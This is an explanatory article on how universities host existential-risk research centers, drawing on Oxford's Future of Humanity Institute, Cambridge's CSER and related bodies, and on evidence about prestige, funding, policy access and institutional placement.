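# Universities as Hosts for Existential-Risk Research Centers

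## What a university host provides and what it controls

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The second kind includes disasters that some people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilization. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An existential-risk research center is a group of scholars whose main job is to study how likely such threats are, which deserve attention first, and what governments, companies and scientists could do about them. The best-known centers opened inside Oxford and Cambridge, while others work as independent nonprofits. A university that hosts a center employs its staff, holds its money and signs its contracts.

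Most of the evidence on how this arrangement works comes from three university centers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with three years of funding. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, and the centre is still open.

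The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, ran from 2018 to the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, and existential risk was one of several topics.

### Why the work is hard to place

Academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. FHI started with none of these, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a longtime FHI researcher who calls it neither complete nor unbiased. The lack of a disciplinary home complicated hiring from the start. FHI mixed philosophers with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, but its appointment panels included academics from outside the institute, who had to be able to make sense of a candidate's output. With only three salaried researchers besides the director, FHI also took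 on less relevant work to pay the bills. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

The claims are also speculative, in a way that goes deeper than a shortage of data. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so researchers have to estimate very small probabilities from theory. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg himself worked on what goes wrong when they do. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator destroys the planet, and suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their theory or arithmetic contains a serious mistake. The total risk is then the sum of two terms:

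P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The physicists have calculated only the probability of disaster if their calculation is correct. The total risk also includes the chance that the calculation is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. This second term could be far larger, because the chance of a flaw is a million times the published figure and nobody knows how likely disaster would be in that case. Such work can be rigorous but give a hiring committee little to check against experiment. Sandberg recalls that several FHI topics once met "sneers of derision" and became respectable some years later.

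The field also changes quickly. Human enhancement was FHI's main interest until about 2010. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, added a program on AI governance in 2017, and later took up the moral status of digital minds. AI now changes within months, while a typical grant or research contract runs for two or three years. A university center can move fast when it already employs the right people. In early 2020, for example, FHI researchers set up a pandemic forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. To recruit people for a new subject, however, the center needs its host to act.

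### A center is usually not a legal person

A university is a legal person, which means that the law allows it to own property, employ people, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The University of Cambridge, for example, is a common law corporation whose formal title is "The Chancellor, Masters, and Scholars of the University of Cambridge". It is also a charity supervised by the Office for Students, England's higher-education regulator.

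A center inside a university normally has no legal standing of its own. In law it is a name for some of the university's employees and part of its budget. It may not even appear on the organization chart. The University of Oxford's chart from June 2024 shows the faculties and the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research school, but omits sub-units of academic departments, such as FHI had been (University of Oxford, 2024). A university can set up a company or a joint venture for a project, and Oxford has an approval process for doing so. A center that has not been set up in a similar way needs the university's signature for nearly everything.

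Employment is the most important thing a university host controls. The University of Oxford's financial regulations, *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), require the head of a unit to get written authorization from the central personnel office before issuing any employment contract. Staff are paid through the university payroll on approved scales unless a committee specifically approves another arrangement. Externally funded staff cannot have a contract that outlasts the funding for their post, unless it is an open-ended contract of a kind the university can terminate, so a center with a three-year grant cannot simply promise someone five years of employment.

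Firing people was "basically impossible within the University", in Sandberg's words, so FHI offered two- or three-year contracts, took chances on unusual candidates, and renewed perhaps 30% of the contracts. This let FHI's leaders part with researchers who did not fit, but it also meant that whoever controlled renewals could end the institute without dismissing anyone.

Oxford also controls how its centers handle money. Every bank account is in the university's name and needs the approval of its senior finance officers. A central Gift Registry handles donations, no unit may invest on its own, and borrowing requires the permission of the university's Council. A center may therefore have enough money in its account and still be unable to spend it without help. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails to get a single small grant into the institute's account within the faculty, after both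 the funder and the university had approved it. This is one anecdote from people with a grievance, who presumably remembered it because it was bad.

The host university decides who may sign a center's contracts. At the University of Oxford, the Vice-Chancellor and Registrar can sign any contract. Below them, the Chief Financial Officer and the Executive Director of Research Services can sign research contracts, and the Director of Estates can sign contracts for buildings. These officers can delegate, so a center's director may be lent some signing power. The University of Cambridge lets heads of departments sign contracts in the ordinary course of business, within the funds they are responsible for. Research contracts go to its Research Operations Office and leases to its Estates Division. Cambridge departments also bear the costs and losses from their contracts, which gives a head of department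 a reason to review a center's unusual proposal carefully.

A center cannot rent its own offices either. At Oxford a central committee authorizes leases, with a subcommittee handling those up to £2 million. Any allocation of a building with more than 600 square metres of floor space needs a vote of Congregation, the university's assembly of academics and senior staff. FHI still had adequate space. For most of its existence it was in an office building with other small university groups, and in 2021 it moved to a converted school that it shared with GPI and several nonprofits. Regulations also restricted minor uses of space, barring FHI's members from using a nap room in the new building.

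A university host can control a center's name and website, which is easy to overlook until the center loses access to them. Oxford protects the expressions "Oxford University" and "University of Oxford" in teaching and research, and has a central strategy for trade marks and domain names. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, two years before it closed, and the last statement of aims on the site dated from 2020.

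This control comes with services that a small charity would have to buy or do without. Oxford's central offices arrange insurance, give tax advice, negotiate grant conditions and deal with legal threats. A center needs the Registrar's approval to go to court, but the university helps it respond to lawsuits.

A host's other powers also let it close a center. FHI had no legal existence separate from its university, so it could not continue after its faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and let the last contracts lapse. When a center closes, its staff can take some of their work with them. Under its statutes, the University of Oxford does not claim copyright in books, articles or lectures unless it specifically commissioned them. It does claim inventions, related know-how, and any software or databases that might reasonably have commercial value, though it can waive those rights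 in writing. The university also holds unspent grant money, so a team that wants to take it has to negotiate with both the university and the funder.

### Five hosting models

Founders can choose from several structures. A *faculty institute* belongs to one department or faculty, which controls its appointments and budget. An *umbrella institute* is a university body that houses several interdisciplinary centers. In the *paired nonprofit* model, the center stays inside the university, and a separate charity raises money, hires people or buys services for it. An *affiliated institute* is legally independent but has an agreement with a university, for instance to share professors or students. An *independent nonprofit* has its own board and payroll and no host. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, but individual agreements vary, especially for affiliated institutes.

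| Model | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Who can dismiss the director | Who can award degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty institute | The university, through the faculty | The university, in the faculty's budget | The university, usually at the faculty's request | The university |
| Umbrella institute | The university, through the umbrella body | The university, in the umbrella body's budget | The university, usually at the umbrella body's request | The university |
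| Paired nonprofit | The university for the center's staff, the charity for its own | Each holds its own funds | The university for the center's director, the charity's board for the charity's head | The university |
| Affiliated institute | The institute, sometimes with the university for shared professors | The institute | The institute's board | The partner university, for students enrolled there |
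| Independent nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Nobody, unless it obtains degree-awarding powers |

FHI was a faculty institute, but the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body, provided about 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016. That funding did not change who employed the staff. CSER is now one of three Cambridge centers in an umbrella institute, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute opened in November 2023 with CSER as a founding center, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Such a move from a university into a separate legal entity is called a spin-out. According to Sandberg, the team left to escape restrictions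 from the faculty's administration.

Moving a center from a faculty to an umbrella institute changes who sits above the director, which may matter a great deal from day to day, but the university still employs the staff and holds the money. An affiliated institute is legally different because a board outside the university takes over both roles. The effect of dismissal also depends on the director's position. A professor who directs a center may lose the directorship but keep the chair, whereas a director whose only job is the center may be left without a post when the contract ends.

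The last column is the hardest for an independent organization to replicate with money. In 2018 FHI began funding Oxford doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology whose work fitted its interests. An outside charity could have paid for similar scholarships, but it would have needed a university to award the doctorates and academics there to supervise the students.

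### The trade-off

CSER's founders said they wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of the university's reputation in science, toward humanity's long-term future. A university's reputation is valuable to a center partly because the university restricts who can use it. An Oxford post impresses a minister or a journal editor because a panel of academics had to agree to it, and an Oxford grant carries some assurance because the university reviews any donation or research award of £20,000 or more before accepting it. These same checks also slow and constrain the center.

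Bostrom seems to have seen both drawbacks and benefits in Oxford's bureaucracy. In a 2018 poem, he called the university a "big creaky wheel" with a horror of setting precedents, but praised its "magisterial inefficiency" for leaving hiding places where odd ideas could grow. Sandberg is harsher about the final years, which he describes as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He also concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received elsewhere in Oxford, so some of the friction probably came from the way FHI dealt with the university.

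It is also doubtful that every university rule is worthwhile. Outside members on an appointment panel plausibly add to the standing of the person they appoint, even when they block someone the center wanted, but the 308 emails added to no one's standing. How much a founder should give up for a university's name depends on how far the center can have the rules that add standing without the ones that don't, and on whether placing it elsewhere in the university, or setting up a charity alongside it, can separate the two.

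## Estimating what affiliation is worth in prestige, students and policy access

A center at Oxford or Cambridge that publishes well, attracts good students and briefs ministers might have done the same elsewhere. Strong universities hire people who were already likely to succeed, so a center's record overstates what its host contributed. A founder needs to know how the same people would have done without the university. Researchers have run experiments that partly answer this question for prestige. For students and policy access there are only case histories, and the best available check is whether independent organizations attract similar students and get similar access to policymakers.

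### Prestige

Journal and conference reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. If a university's name sways reviewers, its papers should do better under single-blind review.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, made this comparison at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group. They used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then estimated how much names and affiliations affected the other group's verdicts after accounting for that quality.

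A paper from a university in the world's top 50 for computer science had 1.58 times the odds of a positive review, with a plausible range from about 1.1 to 2.3. Having a famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, and having an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10. For an average paper with none of these advantages, the coefficients imply about a 14% chance that a given reviewer's review is positive. Affiliation with a top-50 university raises that to about 20%.

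The true effect may be smaller. Scores from two blinded reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so they are a noisy measure of quality. Some of the apparent advantage of top universities may therefore reflect real differences in quality that the scores didn't capture. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see affiliations favored papers from top universities and companies.

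Having mostly academic authors multiplied the odds by only 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This result got little attention, but it may be the study's most useful one for a founder. Being at an institution that computer scientists already admired did help, whether it was a university or a company.

A famous person may help more than a famous institution. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper that Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations had named nobody:

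| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Both men worked at Chapman University in California, so their affiliation explains none of this. It was a single paper, and few centers will have a Nobel laureate. Still, the result suggests that a well-known director keeps a good deal of prestige when changing employers, and that a center should be careful about attributing the director's reputation to its host.

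The effect of affiliation can nearly vanish when researchers vary only the university. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts that differed only in the authors' institution. Any average difference was probably below 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Political scientists were less likely to pick an abstract for a conference when it came from the more prestigious university. But nothing was at stake, and the participants had agreed to read the abstract carefully. In ordinary life, a university's name may matter earlier, when a busy person decides what to read. Nielsen and colleagues also cite a study of real decisions on 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association, in which prestigious US institutions gained more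 than others when reviewers could see where the authors worked.

None of these experiments compared a university center with an independent institute. The closest is an older study by Peters and Ceci, which Tomkins and colleagues describe. Peters and Ceci took twelve papers that prestigious authors had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and affiliations, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". The journals spotted three of them. Of the nine that went through full review, they rejected eight, often citing serious flaws in method. These rejections can't be attributed to affiliation alone, because Peters and Ceci also changed the authors' names and had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names. Some of the papers would probably have been rejected even with their original names and affiliations. When a large machine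 learning conference sent some papers through two parallel committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers the first had accepted.

Some evidence also suggests that working outside a university is no handicap. In a randomized experiment at the *American Economic Review*, Blank (1991) found that authors at nonacademic institutions had lower acceptance rates when referees did not know who had written the paper. Authors at top-ranked universities did about equally well either way. The nonacademic group presumably included central banks and other places that economists respect, so a new charity shouldn't expect the same treatment.

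Double-blind review, which hides affiliations from reviewers, is more common in the social sciences and humanities than in the natural sciences, so a center's philosophers may gain less from their university affiliation in peer review than its computer scientists do. Economics is a partial exception because the American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review.

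### Students and grants

FHI's doctoral scholarships and CSER's master's degree needed a university, but other training programs are easier to run without one. FHI started its Research Scholars Programme in 2018 because, according to Sandberg, many applicants for its jobs seemed too focused on narrow topics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, led the program, which let promising young researchers work at the institute for two years. An independent institute can offer the same kind of post, since it provides a salary and colleagues but no degree. Oxford's name probably made the offer safer for someone who hoped for an academic career afterwards, but FHI never ran the program without Oxford, so nobody knows how many applicants it would have lost.

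The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) ran a predoctoral program in economics, which gave people research jobs before they started a PhD. GPI lists 14 placements, including two at Chicago, two at the London School of Economics, and others at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Columbia. The list is impressive, but it doesn't show how many people took part or where they would have gone without the program. GPI could choose among strong applicants, and economics admissions committees rely heavily on letters from economists they know. An independent body that employs economists known to those committees could probably place people well too, as the US Federal Reserve does with its research assistants. GPI also hosted 20 academic workshops and a summer fellowship, neither of which needs a university.

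FHI's most prestigious academic grant was €2 million from the European Research Council (ERC) to study how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. The ERC funds a named researcher at a host institution in the European Union or an associated country, and the host can be a private research organization independent of any university. In practice, though, the researcher needs an outstanding academic record and the host needs staff who can manage European grant accounts, and both are easier to find at a large university.

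The ERC money was also a small part of FHI's later income. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI probably didn't need Oxford to be eligible for these grants, since Open Philanthropy also funded independent nonprofits. Being in Oxford also made the grants harder to spend. Much of the 2018 grant went unused because the faculty had little capacity to process hires and later froze hiring.

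Oxford mattered more for FHI's funding at the start. Between 2006 and 2012 the institute received £1.3 million from the entrepreneur James Martin through the Oxford Martin School, which he funded. An independent group of unknown philosophers could not have applied to the School, and might not have found another patron. A founder who already has a donor gains much less from a university's access to funding than Bostrom did in 2005.

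### Policy access

FHI's researchers had plenty of contact with policymakers. Sandberg names eight whom the UK Parliament invited to present. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's AI governance team, presented to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy.

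Some of this appears in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research, which helps determine how much public money each university gets. Universities submit impact case studies, short accounts of how their research changed something outside academia. The University of Oxford's 2021 case study *AI* is about FHI's work. Cotton-Barratt testified to a House of Commons committee in March 2016, and the committee later recommended a standing commission on artificial intelligence. Bostrom testified in October 2017 to a House of Lords committee that later recommended more funding for PhD places in AI.

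These results are weaker than they sound. The government may never act on a committee's recommendation, and many other witnesses also gave evidence. Universities write case studies to win points, so they have a strong incentive to claim that testimony caused a recommendation that followed it.

Oxford's contribution is even harder to estimate. Much of the case study is about *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, which sold more than 250,000 copies. Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher, wrote a book on existential risk that the UK prime minister quoted at the UN General Assembly. People who write books like these get invitations wherever they work, though an Oxford post may have helped the books get attention.

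Independent organizations also reach policymakers. Anyone can send written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry, as Avin, Sundaram and colleagues did for CSER in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, on extreme risks. In 2021 FHI researchers co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on the UK's resilience to such risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, published it, and a government minister mentioned it favorably in a speech. Sandberg judges that the Centre for the Governance of AI has also had great success since leaving Oxford. A university's name probably helps most with officials who have never heard of the field and need a quick reason to trust someone.

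CSER's best example is easier to trace. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, another 2021 case study, Cambridge PhD student Natalie Jones co-wrote a 2018 paper that recommended a parliamentary group on future generations. CSER researchers then created one with members of both houses, and the center ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator said it "would not exist" without CSER's research. The coordinator is an ally, but the statement concerns a specific proposal that the same people then carried out. The university's contribution was also fairly concrete, since Jones was a student there.

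Cambridge also supplied senior people who already had access. The economist Partha Dasgupta, who had been at Cambridge since 1992, became CSER's chair. The same university case study includes a workshop he co-organized at the Vatican in May 2014, after which he urged the Pope to speak about climate change. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived more than a year later, so the new center could hardly have given him that access. But being at Cambridge made it much easier for the center to recruit him.

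The clearest case of policy access through a university is Evidence Exchange, a program to help civil servants find fellowships, secondments and courses at research organizations. It started on 1 February 2026 with £3.75 million from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, according to King's College London's *King's joins new national consortium, Evidence Exchange* (2026). Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy leads the consortium, which includes CSER and six universities besides Cambridge. Alexandru Marcoci, an assistant professor at CSER, is one of the investigators, and CSER has advertised a research post on the program with funding until July 2029.

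If CSER had been a charity, it would have struggled to join on these terms. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, and Apolitical, which offers online training to public servants, are project partners rather than consortium members. Partnership may be enough for an institute that mainly wants to meet officials, but one that wants a salaried post and a share in running the program has a better chance inside a university.

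### Who lent prestige to whom

A center may also bring its host prestige, which affects how much patience it can expect from the host. FHI's supporters and critics argued about this in April 2024, when they commented on Sandberg's report on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of FHI's staff and funders belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. One commenter asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with Oxford at all, given that it brought in prestige and funding. Another, posting as Rebecca, was baffled that anyone thought Oxford had gained prestige from FHI, rather than FHI from Oxford.

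Cotton-Barratt answered that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford, benefited a lot from it, and would pay it back later "with interest". He noted that the metaphor is imperfect because a center loses no prestige when it repays. A commenter, Linch, went further, arguing that FHI would have given Oxford more than it took, especially if the university had let it thrive.

The skeptics replied that influence is different from prestige, because an idea can spread without its author's name and a famous person can embarrass an employer. Another commenter, Arepo, thought that the short list of papers FHI's admirers cite would look unremarkable to an ordinary philosophy faculty as the output of nearly two decades, and that Bostrom's fame rested on a handful of them.

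The REF gives a rough measure of what the faculty gained. In 2021 Oxford came 19th in the UK in philosophy by average score, according to Leiter Reports' *REF 2021 results for philosophy* (2022), but first by "research power", which also factors in staff numbers. Impact made up a quarter of the overall result, and FHI's case study was one of eight from Oxford philosophy in REF 2021's *Impact case study database*, so it directly accounted for about 3% of the faculty's result. FHI's publications and staff also counted, but Oxford's standing in philosophy probably didn't depend on the institute.

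Cotton-Barratt's account still fits the dates better than the claim that Oxford got nothing. FHI opened without a track record, and by 2014 the faculty was already using its work. At least two of Oxford's seven philosophy case studies that year drew on Bostrom's ideas, one on existential risk and one on whether we live in a computer simulation.

Benefiting Oxford didn't protect FHI, however. The 2021 case study covers the period up to the end of 2020, the year the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The faculty could take credit for the institute's past work without keeping the institute, because the REF lets a university claim the impact of research done there even after the researchers have left. Much of FHI's fame also went to Oxford as a whole, while the philosophy faculty had to deal with the institute's paperwork. A founder who expects future prestige to earn goodwill should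 find out whether the people whose goodwill is needed will receive any of that prestige.

### Questions for a new center

A founder can get a rough estimate by working through some questions before approaching a university.

- **Who will judge the center's work in its first few years, and will they see its address?** List the journals, conferences, funders and officials that matter, and cross out those that use double-blind review. Suppose a technical group submits 20 papers a year to single-blind conferences, with four reviewers each. The WSDM coefficients imply about 16 positive reviews from a top university instead of 11, and this probably overstates the gain.
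- **Do people in the field admire this particular university?** The experiments give little reason to pay much for a university that they don't.
- **What does the director already get without it?** Invitations and grants from before the director joined a famous university are better evidence than later ones. If there are none, the host's name is worth more.
- **Which plans need a university by law or by a funder's rules?** Degrees do. For grants, ask each funder whether an independent institute can lead an application, or only join as a partner.
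- **Would a looser tie be enough?** A visiting post for the director or a professor willing to supervise a few students may supply most of what the center needs.
- **What will the host gain, and when?** Ask which office will count the center's papers, overheads and case studies as its own, and whether that office will also process the center's contracts.

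## Choosing between a single faculty and a cross-faculty institute

Suppose an existential-risk center wants to hire a virologist to work with its philosophers. If the center belongs to a philosophy faculty, philosophers will help choose the candidate and will judge the virologist's papers by their own standards. The faculty's administrators will process the contract, and its chair will have to defend the post in committee if someone elsewhere in the university objects. In a cross-faculty institute, different people handle these tasks, and they have different reasons to help.

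### FHI in the philosophy faculty

Oxford's rules for permanent academic posts give a faculty a lot of influence over hiring. The University of Oxford's *Joint appointment procedures*, updated in January 2026, cover associate professors whom the university employs jointly with a college. The selection committee normally has seven members. When the university is the main employer, the faculty or department picks four of them, the college picks two, and the division (a group of faculties, such as Humanities) picks one. A candidate needs at least four votes, so the faculty's four members can block anyone if they vote together. The divisional board and the college must then both approve the committee's choice.

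A center's director has no automatic seat on this committee. The faculty may appoint experts in the subject, such as virologists, from other departments or from outside Oxford, but it can easily leave them out.

FHI mostly hired researchers on fixed-term contracts, which these procedures don't cover, but faculty members sat on its hiring panels too, and they could be open-minded. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes how Sandberg, who had a PhD in computational neuroscience, was hired after he explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff assessing him and told them he was also good at web design.

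Senior hires were much harder, and Sandberg writes that arranging one was nearly impossible when the person's home discipline belonged to another faculty. The likely reason is that a senior economist needs economists to vouch for their work and probably wants a place in the economics department, which has its own priorities. Philosophers also have little reason to give a senior post to an economist. Such hires were still possible, since Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led the AI governance team.

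FHI also had trouble hiring people without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant a postdoctoral post at an elite university. According to Sandberg, this sometimes prevented the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. He gives no numbers, and a faculty could fairly reply that credentials are one of the few things a panel can check when it can't assess the research itself. But the rule excludes strong candidates in a field that developed partly outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known early writers on the dangers of AI, left high school to teach himself. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and co-wrote research with Bostrom, but a panel that expected an elite postdoc would presumably have turned him down for a job.

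The faculty and FHI also disagreed about what the staff should produce. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years FHI had tried hard to satisfy academics. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, though Sandberg concedes that some of this work was done to fulfill grants. After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, donors offered money with fewer conditions, and FHI had less need to publish what philosophers wanted to read. It also came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the faculty was responsible for a lot of research that its members were poorly placed to judge.

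A philosophy faculty's office is set up for philosophers, who mainly need salaries, books and travel. From 2013 to 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study how shared models of catastrophe risk could endanger the whole insurance industry. As far as Sandberg knows, this was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford philosophy. An engineering department would have signed many such contracts before. FHI employed its own operations staff to handle work the faculty office wasn't set up to do, which made it vulnerable when they left. After Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles, left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

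Philosophy faculties can host such centers. GPI was in the same faculty as FHI, employed economists too, and outlasted FHI. Ough calls it less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". The faculty has also recruited across disciplines for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The University of Oxford's *Job Description* for one three-year post there, in AI ethics and law, names the Faculty of Philosophy as the department and has the fellow report to the institute's director. Philosophers already know how to assess work in ethics, even when it is combined with law, but the further a center's hires are from ethics, the more the center depends on the faculty's goodwill.

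A center that picks the wrong faculty may not be able to switch. FHI's leaders discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics in the institute's later years, but the transfer never happened.

### The Oxford Martin School

The Oxford Martin School exists for research that doesn't fit a single department. James Martin funded it in 2005 with a gift of more than £70 million, then the largest in Oxford's history. The School gives Oxford academics funding for a limited time and also employs some researchers itself. It funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) but did not employ its researchers.

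While the faculty wanted philosophy papers, the School wanted FHI to look out for long-term issues that cut across the specific problems its other institutes worked on. Ian Goldin, who ran the School, also wanted researchers to answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change the world. If they could, the School would support their policy outreach anywhere. This suited FHI better. Martin also took a personal interest in FHI, and Sandberg recalls him arguing for it on his visits to Oxford. But Martin died in 2013, and the School's second large grant to FHI, £1.2 million for research on future technology, covered only 2012 to 2014.

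The Oxford Martin School still funds research for limited periods. Its call for the 2026 round, *Opportunities for research funding*, offered between £250,000 and £1 million for two to five years. Applicants had to come from at least two departments, and the School expected to pay for 5% to 20% of each applicant's time. It wanted "high-risk high-reward" ideas that research councils would be unlikely to fund, and a plan for continuing the project after the School's money ran out. The School's management committee decides who gets the money. The previous round had looser terms. The School's *Research funding* (2024) set no minimum number of departments and mentioned past budgets from £100,000 and programs as short as one year.

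Research on existential risk fits these terms, but a new center would struggle to meet them. Every applicant must already have an Oxford contract that outlasts the proposed research, so few of FHI's researchers, who had short contracts, could have applied for even the shortest program. A founder from outside Oxford would need two established academics to apply, and the School doesn't fund research outside the university. In practice, the School provides money and contacts to people whose jobs a department has already secured.

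Competition is also stiff. In one earlier round, the Oxford Martin School chose four programs from more than 60 ideas. On 7 October 2026, it announced the latest four, with about £1 million each, after a year-long competition. Their topics are speeding up the switch from fossil fuels to electricity, producing hydrogen underground, finding safer antifungal drugs, and understanding how the immune system ages. None is about AI or existential risk, although resistant fungi threaten food supplies and human health.

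The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School funding call* describes a separate competition for an extra £1 million program on the effects of generative AI, with applications due in January 2026. The School and OpenAI were each to pay half. Because OpenAI's models are an obvious subject for the research, a center that wants to criticize AI companies should consider OpenAI's role as a funder before applying.

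The Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative is closer to what a new center would want, because the School itself is the employer. The *Job Description* for the initiative's program manager lists the School as the department, within the Social Sciences division. The manager reports to Robert Trager, one of the initiative's co-directors, and has a professional reporting line to the School's head of administration and finance. School staff help with IT, recruitment, events, grants and accounts. The manager must also work closely with finance and administrative staff in partner departments, including engineering, politics and the Blavatnik School of Government. A cross-faculty institute therefore still has to deal with the departments' paperwork, and may add some, but it has an office that routinely handles it.

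The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has assembled the kind of mixed team that FHI struggled to appoint. It lists a legal researcher, a lead for technical AI governance, several postdoctoral researchers and Toby Ord, who used to work at FHI. The School may not deserve all the credit, because AI governance is a much more respectable subject than it was in 2011.

The School's own grants can't be funding most of this team. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of about £4.25 million over four years, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for a technical program within the initiative. That is more than four times the School's maximum for a program in its regular round. The jobs are still short-term, though. The manager's contract was for three years, and the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics (AI Governance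 Initiative)* (2026) advertises a two-year post. A cross-faculty school can offer a wider choice of people without making their jobs more secure.

### Cambridge's umbrella institute

Cambridge has tried a more permanent arrangement. Since November 2023, CSER has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two other centers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the ethics and social effects of AI, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI develops the technology itself, including language processing and robotics. The institute describes itself as a "useful umbrella structure" in which the three centers continue their own work and collaborate when they see a reason to.

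CSER has kept its name, its subject and its own director. The director at the launch was Matthew Connelly, a historian who had arrived from Columbia University that summer. His plans included a history of ideas about the end of the world and a project applying machine learning to declassified documents. A historian with an interest in machine learning is hard to place in a single discipline, so the arrangement leaves at least some room for unusual appointments.

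The three directors report to the institute's director, who at the launch was the philosopher Stephen Cave. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, although its staff include computer scientists and robotics experts. When the university allocates money or posts, Cave can speak for all three centers, which together have more staff, students and public attention than CSER alone. He also has to choose between them when their priorities conflict. A center that reported directly to the School would have less influence, but it wouldn't have to agree with two other centers first.

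Shared teaching is the most concrete gain. The Institute for Technology and Humanity runs MPhil and PhD programs that a small center would struggle to staff and administer alone. Students also give a university a reason, independent of the next grant, to keep a center open, though a humanities school may then expect the center's researchers to teach more.

CSER may lose some of its distinctness in return. It works on volcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, but the institute has "technology" in its name and its other two centers focus mainly on AI. In the summer of 2026, at least four of the six latest news items on the institute's front page were about AI or digital life. This is weak evidence, because a front page shows what the institute publicizes, not how it spends its money. A better test would be what happens to CSER's volcano research when its grant ends and the institute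 has one post to fill.

Institutes described as umbrellas can give their centers different degrees of autonomy. A director who can set the research agenda but can't choose a hiring panel or carry over a surplus has less independence than the center's name and website suggest. Before joining, a center should get written terms on who appoints its director, who chairs its hiring panels, and whether the institute can move money between centers.

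### How interdisciplinary work fares with reviewers

A center's placement matters more if the people who judge research are harder on work that spans disciplines. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals to one Australian Research Council program over five years. The program covers every discipline in a single national competition, and applicants label their proposals with codes for the fields involved. To measure how interdisciplinary each proposal was, they adapted a measure of biodiversity to these codes. A proposal scored higher the more evenly it was split between fields and the further apart those fields were, so virology with philosophy would score higher than ethics with logic.

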